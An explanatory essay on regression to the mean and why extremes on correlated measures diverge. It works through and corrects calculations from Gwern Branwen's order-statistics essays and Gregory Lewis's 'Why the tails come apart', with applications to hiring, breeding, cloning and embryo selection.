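# Regression to the mean in selection: Gwern Branwen's analyses and Gregory Lewis's "Why the Tails Come Apart"

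## Why does the top scorer usually turn out less extreme than the score?

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme value on one measure to be less extreme, on average, on another measure that tracks the first imperfectly. For example, an employer tests ten applicants and hires the one with the highest score. The test is a proxy, which the employer can measure and uses in place of the job performance that matters. Scores depend on ability, but also on luck, such as a good night's sleep or a few correct guesses. The top scorer was probably above average in both, and the luck does not carry over to the job. So the new employee will usually be good, though not as good as the score suggested.

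Gwern Branwen and Gregory Lewis have both written at length about what this means for selection. Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, calculates what selection gains and how far to discount striking results. Gwern's *‘order statistics’ directory* lists most of the relevant essays: *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and *Genius Revisited Revisited*, all from 2016, then *Dog Cloning For Special Forces* (2018) and *Common Selection Scenarios* (2021). Gwern's *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* is an annotated list of the errors that follow when researchers forget regression to the mean. Lewis posted *Why the tails come apart* on the forum LessWrong on 1 August 2014, under the name Thrasymachus. In it, Lewis (2014) asked why the tallest basketball players are not the best ones, and connected the answer to regression to the mean and to the winner's curse,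 the tendency for the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated.

Galton discovered this effect much earlier and described it in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). He found that adult children deviated from average height about two-thirds as much as their parents' mean height did, while the parents of an unusually tall or short person deviated only one-third as much as that person.

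### True value plus noise

The usual model splits a score into two parts:

score = true value + noise

The true value is what a person would score on average over many sittings if they neither learned nor tired. The noise is the difference between a given score and the true value. It averages zero and is unrelated to the true value.

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. On the IQ scale, one SD is 15 points, so the variance is 225. Because the noise is unrelated to the true values, the variance of the scores is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. Reliability is the share of the scores' variance that comes from the true values. If an IQ test has a reliability of 0.8, real differences between people account for 180 of the 225, and noise accounts for the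 other 45.

Correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities move together, from -1 to 1. For normal (bell-curve) variables, r is also the number of standard deviations (SDs) to expect on one measure for each SD on the other. Its square, the variance explained, is the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts linearly. People often confuse r with its square. At a correlation of 0.5, one measure explains a quarter of the variance in the other, but someone 2 SD above the mean on the first will on average be 1 SD above the mean on the second.

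Kenny's *Standard Formulation* relates a test's reliability to two correlations. The correlation between two sittings of the same test equals the reliability, provided true scores haven't changed in between. The correlation between scores from a single sitting and true scores is the square root of the reliability. For the IQ test, the correlation is 0.8 between sittings and about 0.89 between measured and true scores.

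The rule for discounting a score follows from the slope of a regression line, the best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another. The slope is the correlation, r, times the SD of the predicted quantity, divided by the SD of the predictor. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, apply this to heights. With an SD of 2 inches for parents, 2.8 inches for children and a correlation of 0.5, the slope is 0.7, so a parent 2 inches (1 SD) above average is predicted to have a child 1.4 inches (0.5 SD) above average.

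Now let the score predict the true value. The correlation is the square root of the reliability. The ratio of the two SDs is also the square root of the reliability, since reliability is the ratio of the two variances. Multiply them and the slope is simply the reliability:

expected true value = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

A person who scores 130 on a test with mean 100 and reliability 0.8 has an expected true value of 100 + 0.8 × 30, or 124. If they sit the test again, 124 is also the best guess for the new score.

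The guess should lean downwards because more people have true values below a high score than above it. Someone can reach 130 with a true value of 124 and 6 points of good luck, or with a true value of 136 and 6 points of bad luck. The two kinds of luck are equally likely, but in this model people at 124 are about seven times as common as people at 136. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, make the same point with a quincunx, a board of pins down which balls tumble at random. A ball that ends up well out to one side most likely started nearer the middle, since that is where most of the balls were.

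The 124 is an average. The true values of people who score 130 spread around it with an SD of 6 points, so about one in six of these people has a true value above 130.

The psychologist Truman Kelley proposed the rule. *Regressed Score Estimates* (Brennan, 2022) shows that the rule's assumption of a straight-line relationship conflicts with some traditional assumptions of test theory. A similar tension appears if we hold the person fixed instead of the score. Someone whose true value is 130 will average 130 over many sittings, but the rule's estimates will average 124, which is 6 points too low. The rule is still right on average for the group of people who scored 130. An employer who sees only scores is dealing with such groups, so the rule is the appropriate one for selection.

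### Two misreadings

Regression to the mean occurs backwards in time as well as forwards, so it is not a force that pulls exceptional people towards the average. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, stresses that tall children have parents who are, on average, less tall than they are, and no child's height can have affected its parents' height. Similarly, students who top the midterm tend to do less well on the final, and students who top the final tend to have done less well on the midterm, even if nobody's effort or ability has changed.

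In *Scientific Misunderstanding*, Kellen and Spektor (2026) reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, who had described regression as universal wherever two measures correlate imperfectly. They argue that regression is a property of certain joint distributions, not a tendency of individuals, and that some distributions even show regression away from the mean. They are right that "universal" is too strong for every single score, but the objection has little force for selection from the top. Suppose two measures have the same distribution, not necessarily normal, and we select everyone above some cutoff on the first. That group cannot average higher on the second measure than it did on the first, because no group of its size can average higher on the second measure than that measure's own top scorers.

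Extremes can keep moving inwards without everybody ending up in the middle. Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions, with a correlation just under 0.8. The mean was close to 90 mmHg both times and the spread hardly changed. Yet the 285 people whose first readings were high averaged more than 2 mmHg lower the second time, while other people, whose first readings had been normal, rose and took their places at the top. A doctor who called back only the 285 would see an improvement even though nobody had been treated.

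When both measures are in SD units, the part of the second that the first predicts has variance r squared, and the unpredictable remainder has variance 1 − r squared. These add up to 1, so the group is as spread out on the second measure as on the first.

### How high the best of ten will score

The rule starts from a known score, which an employer who plans to hire the top scorer doesn't have before the test. The employer can use the expected maximum instead, which is the average value of the largest of n random draws. Here n is the number of people who take the test, so the expected top score depends on how many do. The maximum is an order statistic, meaning a value defined by its rank in a sample.

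*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern, 2016) tabulates the expected maximum of samples from a normal distribution. The best of two draws averages 0.56 SD above the mean, the best of five 1.16, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of a hundred 2.51. Returns diminish quickly, since going from two applicants to ten adds about 0.97 SD, and it takes another ninety to add the same again. As an independent check, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected gap of 3.078 SD between the highest and lowest of ten draws. By symmetry, the highest averages half that, or 1.539 SD, above the mean.

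One table works for every normal distribution if you multiply its values by the SD and add the mean. On the IQ scale, for example, the best of ten averages about 123.

Gwern writes that the expected maximum "has no exact formula", which is a little loose. An exact expression exists, and Cook, in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version. For the largest draw to land at x, one of the n draws must land there and the other n − 1 must fall below it. Write φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) for the share of the distribution below x, and the average comes out as

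expected maximum = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

with the integral running over all values of x. The trouble is that Φ is itself an integral that no combination of elementary functions can express, and here it appears raised to a power. A computer can evaluate the whole thing to any precision. What nobody has is a tidy closed form. Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, reproduces the solutions for small n, which start pleasantly with 1/√π for two draws and have reached (5/2)π^(−3/2) arccos(−23/27) by five. For general n none is known.

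Hence the approximations. Chen and Tyler published a handy one in 1999:

expected maximum ≈ Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the distribution back into SDs. The reasoning behind its shape is short. All n draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, so with 0.5 in place of 0.5264 the formula would give the median of the top score. Top scores have a longer tail above than below, which puts their mean slightly higher than their median, and 0.5264 makes up the difference. Gwern found the formula about 0.3 IQ points too low on average for n up to 1,000, with a worst error of nearly a whole point. That worst case is n = 1, where there is nobody to choose between, so it hardly counts against the formula.

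*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a newer alternative, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for n from 2 to 100 million.

People also use a much cruder expression, √(2 ln n), but it is only an upper bound, and Gwern calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". All values below are in SDs.

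| n | Exact | Chen and Tyler | Balakrishnan and colleagues | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 3.03 |

At n = 10 the bound is 40% too high, and at n = 2 it is more than double the right answer. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper that uses the expected maximum in a proof, gives the main correction, which is to subtract (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln n), where γ is about 0.577. For ten draws that removes 0.52 and leaves 1.63, which is tolerable. The correction shrinks very slowly as n grows. Even for the best of ten billion, the bound is 6.79, against a true value of 6.45. The bound is useful here mainly for showing at a glance how slowly the maximum climbs.

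### What the employer gains

The two results now fit together. The winner's expected score is the expected maximum times the SD of the proxy. The regression slope turns a distance on the proxy into a distance on the target, the thing the employer wants, and it equals r times the SD of the target divided by the SD of the proxy. In the product, the proxy's SD cancels:

expected gain = r × expected maximum × SD of the target

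The gain is relative to picking at random. Animal breeders predict the result of a round of selection with a closely related formula, the breeder's equation.

Suppose the employer's test correlates 0.5 with job performance. On average, the top scorer of ten applicants will score 1.54 SD above the average applicant and perform about 0.77 SD above. If one SD of performance were worth $10,000 a year, the test would be worth $7,700 a year for this hire, compared with $15,400 for a perfect test. The test therefore provides half the gain of a perfect one, even though it explains only a quarter of the variance in performance.

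The employer could also keep the test as it is and advertise more widely, but would need nearly 600 applicants instead of ten to reach the same $15,400.

Results vary widely around the 0.77, and about one hire in five will turn out worse than the average applicant. The formula doesn't give the probability that the hire is the best of the ten (a double maximum, first on both measures).

The earlier rule is a special case of this one. When the target is the true value behind the same test, r is the square root of the reliability, and the target's SD is the proxy's SD times that same square root. Multiplying the two square roots gives the reliability. On average, the top scorer among ten people on the IQ test has a score of 123 and a true value of about 118.5.

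The formula uses a single slope, so it assumes the relationship between proxy and target is roughly a straight line, even among the top scorers. The figure of 1.54 applies to ten independent applicants from one population with normally distributed scores. If the scores were heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than in a normal distribution, the expected maximum would be different, and a straight line might no longer describe the relationship at the top.

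## Why is the best on one measure rarely the best on another?

When ten applicants take a test that correlates 0.5 with job performance, the top scorer will be the best performer only a little over a quarter of the time. With a hundred applicants, this falls to about one time in nine.

Lewis gives three examples of this pattern. The average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The men with the fastest recorded tennis serves weren't the best players of their time. The highest earners tend to be very clever, but their intelligence is less extreme than their income.

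Lewis mistakenly put 6 feet 7 inches within a couple of SDs of the average American man's height, but it is more than 3 SDs above. Height therefore matters more in basketball than he implied, though tens of thousands of taller men still don't play in the league.

### Too much of a good thing?

One possible explanation is that too much of a useful trait becomes a disadvantage. Very tall basketball players may lack agility, and tennis players who concentrate on their serve may neglect the rest of their game. Lewis guessed that such hidden trade-offs are common, but doubted that they could explain a pattern this widespread. For example, the tallest people aren't the heaviest, and the smartest parents don't have the smartest children.

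We can tell whether there is a trade-off by comparing average skill at different heights. If extra height eventually became a handicap, the very tallest men would play worse on average than slightly shorter men. Without a trade-off, average skill keeps rising with height, but the best player can still be someone other than the tallest, so the best player's height alone can't show whether there is a trade-off.

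A trade-off among the champions doesn't show that one trait reduces the other, because selection alone can produce it. A commenter under Lewis's post pointed out that if you cut off the top right corner of a scatter plot with a diagonal line, the points beyond the line show a negative correlation. This is Berkson's paradox. The commenter gave the example of the SAT, an American college admission test, where maths and verbal scores correlate positively overall but negatively within a school, because schools tend to take students with similar totals. Likewise, if a coach picks players on height plus agility, the taller players in the squad will tend to be less agile, even if being tall makes nobody less agile.

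### The ellipse and the toy model

Lewis's own explanation uses the shape of a scatter plot. Two correlated normal variables form an elliptical cloud of points, which is narrower when the correlation, r, is stronger. An ellipse has no corner at the top right, so its rightmost point is not its topmost point. If both measures are in SD units and the ellipse reaches k SDs to the right of its center, its rightmost point is only r × k SDs up. Its topmost point is k SDs up but only r × k SDs to the right. The two points are the same only when r = 1. A small sample may have too few points to fill the bulges where these extremes lie, so the stronger the correlation, the larger the sample must be before the top scorers on the two measures visibly differ.

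A commenter found a mistake in the original diagram. Lewis had drawn the line of predicted outcomes parallel to the 45-degree line that represents a perfect correlation. The correct line runs through the leftmost and rightmost points of the ellipse and has slope r. Lewis agreed and revised the post in November 2014.

Another commenter, candide iii, objected that the ellipse restates the pattern without explaining it. This is fair, since drawing the ellipse already assumes the joint distribution. Lewis's toy model gives a better explanation. It assumes that wealth is intelligence plus conscientiousness, and that the two are normally distributed, independent and equally important. Suppose ten people are at +4 SD in intelligence and 500 are at +3 SD. Conscientiousness averages 0 in both groups, so their average totals are 4 and 3.

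But the most conscientious of ten people will be at about +1.54 SD, for a total of 5.54, while the most conscientious of 500 will be at about +3.04, for a total of 6.04. The larger group will contain the richer person about three times in four. Lewis's figure of 500 is slightly high, because the bell curve is only about 33 times as high at +3 SD as at +4, which gives about 330 people. With 330, the expected best total is still about 5.9.

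If ten people exceed +4 SD in intelligence, the whole population is roughly 316,000. The richest person in it will average just under +3.3 SD on each trait, for a total of about 6.5. Higher intelligence has no downside in this model, but the smartest person will average +4.6 SD in intelligence and 0 in conscientiousness, for a total of 4.6.

A commenter applied the same comparison to basketball. One team takes the best ten players from the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34, and the other takes the best ten from the next 100,000 tallest. The commenter estimated that the teams would be about equally good. The second group is about 4 inches shorter on average but has a hundred times as many people to choose from.

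### The angle between two measures

Lewis also gave a geometric argument, which contains a more consequential slip. In it, each measure is a vector listing everyone's distances from the mean. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is r, but Lewis wrote that it is r squared. He concluded that if a factor explains half the variance in an outcome, someone at +4 SD on the factor should be at +2 SD on the outcome.

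That prediction requires r = 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and explains only a quarter of the variance. A factor that explains half the variance has r = 0.71 and an angle of 45 degrees, so the prediction should be +2.83 SD. In Lewis's own toy model, intelligence explains half the variance in wealth, and someone at +4 SD in intelligence has an expected total of 4. The SD of the totals is √2, so 4 is 2.83 SD above the mean. A reader later commented "Not R-square, just R", but the post still contains the error.

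When X and Y are in SD units, the cosine of the angle between the regression line that predicts Y from X and the one that predicts X from Y is 2r/(1 + r²), not r², as Lewis tentatively suggested in a footnote. When r is 0.5, the cosine is 0.8, while r² is 0.25.

Even with the right cosine, the geometry gives only the average outcome for a given score (regression to the mean), not the probability that the same person comes first on both measures.

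### How often does the same case come first twice?

Gwern studied this probability, the chance of a double maximum, in an appendix to the essay on the expected maximum. With two people, the leader on A also leads on B if the differences between them on A and on B have the same sign. For normal variables those differences also correlate r, which gives

P(double maximum) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π  for n = 2

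At r = 0.5, the higher scorer of two people on one measure has a two-thirds chance of also scoring higher on the other. For larger groups, Gwern used simulation to find the correlation at which the top scorer on one measure has a 50% chance of also being top on the other. It is about 0.43 for three people, 0.78 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred.

An exact expression for any n comes from Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, who wanted to know whether different weather stations record their heaviest rain on the same day:

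P(double maximum) = n × E[F(X, Y)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here F(X, Y) is the probability that another random case falls below the case (X, Y) on both measures, and E is the average over all cases. Any of the n cases could be the double winner, and the other n − 1 must all fall below it on both measures. The probability of a double winner depends only on how the ranks on the two measures are related, so replacing everyone's income with its logarithm doesn't change it. This helps with Lewis's income example, where he admitted that SDs could mislead because income isn't normally distributed.

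### Does the probability approach 1/n?

If two measures were unrelated, the top case out of n on one measure would also be top on the other with probability 1/n. Sibuya proved in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, I* (1960) that the maxima of two normal variables become independent as n grows, for any correlation below 1. Gwern concluded that the probability of the same case being top on both approaches 1/n.

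Dombry and colleagues show that when the maxima of two measures become independent in the limit, the probability that the same item is highest on both tends to zero as the number of items, n, grows. But that probability can fall far more slowly than 1/n, as it does for positively correlated normal variables.

Ledford and Tawn (1998), in *Concomitant tail behaviour for extremes*, investigated the limit of this probability. Two years earlier they had introduced the coefficient of tail dependence, η, which describes how quickly joint extremes become rare. The chance that a given case is in the top 1/n on both measures falls roughly as n^(−1/η). For normal variables η is (1 + r)/2, a formula that appears in *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) and that *Graphical models for infinite measures with applications to extremes* (2022) treats as well known. A sample offers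 n chances of such a case, so we multiply by n:

P(double maximum) ≈ constant × n^(−(1 − r)/(1 + r))

The "constant" in fact drifts slowly with n. Dividing by 1/n shows that the advantage over unrelated measures grows roughly as n^(2r/(1 + r)).

Gwern's own simulations at r = 0.25 show this growth. The table compares them with the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula, a substitute for the normal distribution that Gwern used because it has an exact formula. (A copula describes how the ranks of two variables go together.)

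| n | 1/n | Normal | Normal ÷ (1/n) | Substitute | Substitute ÷ (1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 1.16 | 0.580 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 1.48 | 0.274 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.179 | 1.79 | 0.147 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.111 | 2.22 | 0.077 | 1.54 |

At r = 0.25 the exponent is −0.6, so doubling n should reduce the probability to about 66% of its previous value. In the simulation, the probability at n = 20 was 62% of its n = 10 value, compared with the 50% expected under a 1/n rule.

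For normal variables, the ratio of the probability of a double maximum to 1/n keeps growing as n increases. Gwern describes the correlation as a constant-factor boost that fades out, which fits the substitute instead. There the ratio levels off and never exceeds 2, so the boost soon adds very little in absolute terms. With a million cases of normal variables, the probability of a double maximum is about one in three at r = 0.95, though Gwern calls it "near-impossible". At r = 0.5 it is about 0.4%, still more than 3,000 times 1/n.

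### What this means for selection

Gwern's practical advice still holds after the correction. We shouldn't conclude that A doesn't matter to B because the best person on A isn't the best on B. In a group of a hundred people, the top person on A won't be the top person on B 99% of the time if the measures are unrelated, and about 89% of the time if they correlate 0.5. Finding that the top person differs is therefore almost no evidence against a correlation of 0.5.

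In the normal model, the person with the highest score still has the highest expected outcome and is more likely than any other single person to be the best. Lewis applied this to charities. Some other charity is probably better than the one you rated highest, but you don't know which. He thought mainly that donors should be less confident in their top choice, though they might also have reason to spread their money across charities a little sooner.

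One commenter conjectured that as the sample grows, the top scorer becomes almost certain to land in any given top percentile of outcomes, at least for thin-tailed distributions and perhaps for the normal. Lewis replied that in his simulations the percentile seemed not to depend on sample size. The commenter was right about the normal case, provided the correlation r is positive. The top scorer's expected outcome is r times the expected maximum score, which rises without limit as the sample grows, while the spread around that expected outcome stays fixed. At r = 0.5, the top scorer of ten is typically around the 78th percentile for the outcome, and the top scorer of a million is typically above the 99th, though still behind about 7,500 others.

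For most purposes, percentile matters more than rank. Gwern warns against requiring candidates to be the very best on several traits, since this can reject the best candidate overall. In the toy model, the richest person is likely to be very high on both traits but first on neither.

### When the extremes stay together

Lewis's argument relies on large numbers of people just below the top. A commenter gave a counterexample in which the outcome is the factor plus normal noise, and the factor follows a Cauchy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no mean or variance. The case with the highest factor usually had the highest outcome too.

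Lewis answered that the factor varied so much more than the noise, whose SD he took to be 1, that the scatter plot was virtually a straight line. In a thousand draws from a standard Cauchy distribution, the top two are usually more than 100 units apart, so noise with an SD of 1 can't swap them. In a thousand draws from a standard normal distribution, the top two are only about 0.3 apart on average, so the same noise can easily swap them. Near the middle of the Cauchy distribution, cases are close together and the noise does scramble their order.

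A heavy-tailed factor doesn't guarantee that the same person will rank highest on both measures, though. Suppose wealth were the sum of intelligence and one other factor, independent and equally important, each with a Cauchy distribution. In a large population, the richest person would nearly always be richest because of a huge value on just one factor. That factor would be intelligence about half the time, so the richest person would also be the smartest only about half the time, however large the population.

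Extremes can also coincide because they share a cause, as when one large storm brings record rain to several weather stations. Then the chance that one case has the maximum on both measures approaches a positive limit as n grows. Dombry and colleagues prove that for two stations this limit equals Kendall's tau of the limiting maxima. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, is the probability that two random cases come in the same order on both measures minus the probability that they come in opposite orders.

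Markets may behave in the same way. A commenter told Lewis that different sectors are largely uncorrelated in ordinary times but crash together, a pattern called tail dependence. Lewis wondered whether the correlation is always there but only shows when prices move over a wide enough range. Another reader suggested that this happens because most lending and investment passes through one tightly connected financial sector. The estimates in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) suggest that there is tail dependence between the returns of JP Morgan and Citibank.

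This is hard to confirm from data, however. According to *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities* (2013), two variables can be markedly dependent at every observed level and still have independent extremes in the limit.

### From measures to concepts

Lewis returned to the subject in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (24 January 2016), which warns against readily believing that the best option for one purpose is also the best for a quite different one. How suspicious we should be depends on the number of options and the correlation between the two measures. With ten options and a correlation of 0.9, the same option is more likely than not to be best on both. With a hundred options and a correlation of 0.25, the probability is about 4%, so a claim that one option is best on both needs a good argument.

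Scott Alexander extended the idea to concepts in his 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people are asked about positive emotions, and African countries when people are asked how meaningful life is. Alexander argues that "happiness" refers to a bundle of correlated properties, and that people learn the word from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Those cases don't determine how much weight each property should get, so two people can agree about nearly everything and still disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

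The same statistics apply when people disagree about what makes a country happy. Suppose life satisfaction and positive emotion are normally distributed across countries and have a correlation of 0.5. If one person gives double weight to satisfaction and another gives double weight to emotion, their overall ratings will have a correlation of 0.93. They will agree on which of two random countries is happier 88% of the time, but on the happiest of 193 countries only about half the time.

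The country rankings fit this explanation less well. If only the tails came apart, the countries that rank highest on one measure would still do well on the others. But many African countries that rank high on meaning come near the bottom on the 0-to-10 life satisfaction question, which suggests that the two are weakly or even negatively correlated across countries.

Alexander applies the idea to morality. Most moral systems approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but they recommend very different things when taken to extremes. He compares them to train lines that share a route through the middle of a city and then split. He doubts that the metaphor of diverging tails still fits, because people with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, whereas a utilitarian's ideal universe might be abominable to a religious believer.

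His doubt is justified. When two measures have a positive, straight-line relationship, a higher score on one always predicts a higher score on the other, even at the extremes. If pursuing one moral system's goal far enough makes the world worse by another's standards, the relationship has reversed. This is the "too much of a good thing" explanation, which Lewis designed his model not to rely on.

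## How much can selection on a weak predictor gain?

Breeders choose parents for a trait they can measure, such as height or milk yield, but parents pass on only their genes. The measured trait is therefore a proxy, and the offspring of outstanding parents regress towards the mean. The breeder's equation predicts how far:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population average, and the response is how far their offspring's average is above it. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. The equation uses only the additive part, which comes from gene effects that add up, because parents don't pass on whole combinations of genes. Heritability discounts the selection differential in the same way that reliability discounts a test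 score.

Suppose a breeder uses only the top 10% of a population as parents. The parents average about 1.75 SD above the mean, so with a heritability of 0.5 their offspring will average about 0.88 SD above it.

In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern applies the equation to an imaginary population in which only the top third by IQ have children. These parents average about 16 points above the mean. Their children would average 13 points above it if heritability were 0.8, the most optimistic value, and about 8 points if it were a more plausible 0.5. Gwern also cites evidence that people choose tall sperm donors and that the resulting children are 1.23 inches taller. Only one parent is selected, so the selection differential is half the donors' extra height. If height has a heritability of 0.8, the donors must have been about 3 inches taller than average.

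### Why later generations keep the gain

Under unchanged conditions, the grandchildren don't regress further. At a heritability of 0.5, half of the chosen parents' 1.75 SD comes from their genes and half from luck, including a good environment. Their children inherit the genes without the luck, and so average 0.88 SD. Nobody picked these children for their own scores, so their luck averages zero. If they mate at random among themselves, the grandchildren will average 0.88 SD too.

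Individuals still regress, but towards the new mean. The group can lose its advantage in other ways, such as through a worse environment or natural selection in the opposite direction. If all its members have children with unselected outsiders, the advantage halves in a generation through dilution rather than regression.

Because the gain persists, breeders can add to it. Gwern mentions an experiment in which Tryon bred one line of rats for doing well in a maze and another for doing badly. By the seventh generation, the two lines' scores barely overlapped.

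Selecting over many rounds can gain much more than selecting once from the same number of candidates. The best of 48 candidates averages 2.23 SD above the mean. If we instead use 24 rounds of two candidates, with each round centred on the previous winner, the average total gain is 13.5 SD. This idealised calculation assumes perfect measurement and a spread that never shrinks. Gwern calls the effects of raising intelligence by more than about 5 SD completely unknown.

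### Copying one donor

A clone gets all of the donor's genes, including their combinations, but still regresses toward the mean because it doesn't get the donor's luck. Gwern estimates that clones of the world's best donor would average 3 to 4 SD above the mean on the chosen trait. The highest of 8 billion people should be about 6.4 SD above it, so his estimate implies a heritability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

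Gwern's 2018 essay *Dog Cloning For Special Forces* applies this reasoning to military dogs, many of which fail their training. Suppose, for example, that 30% of ordinary candidates pass and that the donor's aptitude is 3 SD above average. With a heritability of 0.5, the donor's clones will average 1.5 SD above, and about 87% of them will pass. Even with a heritability of 0.2, about 53% will pass. A trainer who needs dogs above a fixed standard can therefore gain a lot from cloning an exceptional dog, even if the clones are much less exceptional on average.

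### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs and usually transfers one embryo at a time. Nobody can test an embryo's intelligence, but a lab can read its DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and traits of many thousands of people. Each effect is tiny, and even their sum predicts intelligence only weakly.

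Embryos from one couple also differ less than unrelated people do. The average of two unrelated parents' genetic values has half the variance of one person's value, so half of the additive variance is between families. If the population's total variance is stable, the other half must be between siblings. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping with UK Biobank* shows that embryos' scores in IVF families centre on the parents' average, and some fall above or below both parents.

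Gwern's formula for the gain over a random embryo is therefore

gain in IQ points = expected maximum × √(variance explained / 2) × 15

This is the general gain formula with √(variance explained / 2) as the correlation. Gwern combined about a dozen studies of unrelated people and estimated that common variants could explain about a third of the variance in IQ scores if researchers knew every effect exactly. Half of one-third is one-sixth, and its square root is 0.408, so the best of ten gains 1.54 × 0.408 × 15, or 9.4 points. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 paper Gwern was extending, got 11.5 points by assuming that variants could explain half the variance.

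The best score available in early 2016 explained only 3.5% of the variance, which reduces the gain to about 3 IQ points. Siblings differ by about 12 points on average, so a child chosen this way would outscore a randomly chosen sibling only about 58% of the time.

### What IVF losses leave

The 3-point estimate assumes that the top embryo becomes a child. But many embryos have abnormal chromosomes, some don't survive freezing, and most transfers fail. Gwern simulated these losses with data from two groups of patients. Among cycles that ended in a birth, the average gain was 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. These figures are also historical, because they use the 2016 score.

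The gain shrinks so much because a clinic that transfers embryos in order of score gets the best of only those that could become a baby. *PEStimate*, a paper about a disease-risk calculator, makes the same point that an embryo's score is irrelevant if the embryo never leads to a birth. In Gwern's model of the second group, the average cycle starts with 8.2 embryos. About 35% are normal, 96% of those survive freezing, and 40% of transfers succeed. That leaves an average of 1.1 potential births to choose from, compared with about 0.4 in the first group.

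But both groups had poor prospects. Many patients had suffered repeated miscarriages, and some in the first group carried chromosome rearrangements. Couples with more viable embryos would gain more.

### More embryos or a better score?

Gwern argues that the number of embryos matters more than the accuracy of the score. With a score that explains 5% of the variance within families, the best of four embryos gains 0.230 SD. With one that explains 10%, the best of two gains 0.178 SD. Doubling the number of embryos therefore yields a 29% larger gain than doubling the variance explained.

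With four or more embryos, doubling the variance that the score explains increases the gain more than doubling the number of embryos does. Doubling the variance explained always multiplies the gain by √2, or about 1.41. By Gwern's table of expected maxima, going from two embryos to four multiplies it by 1.82, from three to six by 1.50, and from four to eight by 1.38. Gwern puts the typical number in IVF at about five, so the table contradicts Gwern's claim that a better score helps more only when the number of embryos is "far beyond what we see used in human IVF".

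But those five are embryos, and the gain depends on how many potential births there are. In the second group of patients, who averaged 1.1 potential births per cycle, doubling the number of eggs would raise the average gain by roughly 80%, compared with 41% for doubling the variance explained. Gwern's conclusion is therefore right for patients like these, but only because some embryos are lost before birth, which the example given for it ignores. For a couple with four or more potential births, doubling the variance explained would help more than doubling the number of eggs.

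### Why spread matters

Gwern also points out that extra spread can raise the maximum more than a higher mean does. Raising everyone by 1 SD raises the best of ten by 1 SD. Doubling the spread doubles each candidate's distance from the mean, so the best of ten rises by 1.54 SD. With two candidates, doubling the spread adds only 0.56 SD, so raising the mean is better. Doubling the spread is better with four or more candidates.

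Gwern's charts show a 25% increase in "variance" as worth 0.38 SD on the mean for the best of ten, but the code increases the SD by 25%. Increasing the variance by 25% increases the SD by only 12%, which is worth 0.18 SD.

Spread is also why selecting eggs and sperm separately would beat selecting embryos, if anyone could read the DNA of eggs and sperm without destroying them. A good egg is often paired with a bad sperm, and the two partly cancel out. Assuming the predictor explains one-third of the variance, Gwern calculates a gain of 0.95 SD from combining the best of five eggs with the best of five sperm, twice the 0.47 SD from choosing the best of five embryos.

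That gain is too high for a single couple. The calculation assigns half of the population's additive variance to the eggs and half to the sperm, but one person's eggs or sperm carry only a quarter. (The two quarters add up to the half found between siblings.) The correct gain is 0.67 SD, which is 1.41 times the gain from embryos.

### Small shifts at the extremes

A modest rise in the average can greatly increase the number of people above a high cutoff. Gwern calculates that if all 67,996 American IVF babies of 2013 had gained 9.36 IQ points, close to the theoretical limit for selecting the best of ten embryos, 82 more of them would have IQs above 160. That is 15.5% of the number expected among all American babies that year.

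The figure of 82 is wrong because Gwern's code uses the height of the bell curve at the cutoff instead of the area beyond it. The correct increase is about 23 children. The same error leads Gwern to count 17 million Americans with an IQ of at least 130, when the normal distribution implies about 7 million. The proportion, which should be about 18%, is less affected because the error changes both its numerator and denominator.

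### What the critics dispute

Alexander Gusev, a statistical geneticist, argues in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that selecting embryos for IQ is not very effective. He simulated 100,000 families, each choosing among ten embryos. He puts the maximum gain at about 6 points, based on a 2022 study of siblings in which common variants explained 14% of the variance in IQ. With a 2022 polygenic score that explained 4.9%, the gain is about 3.5 points.

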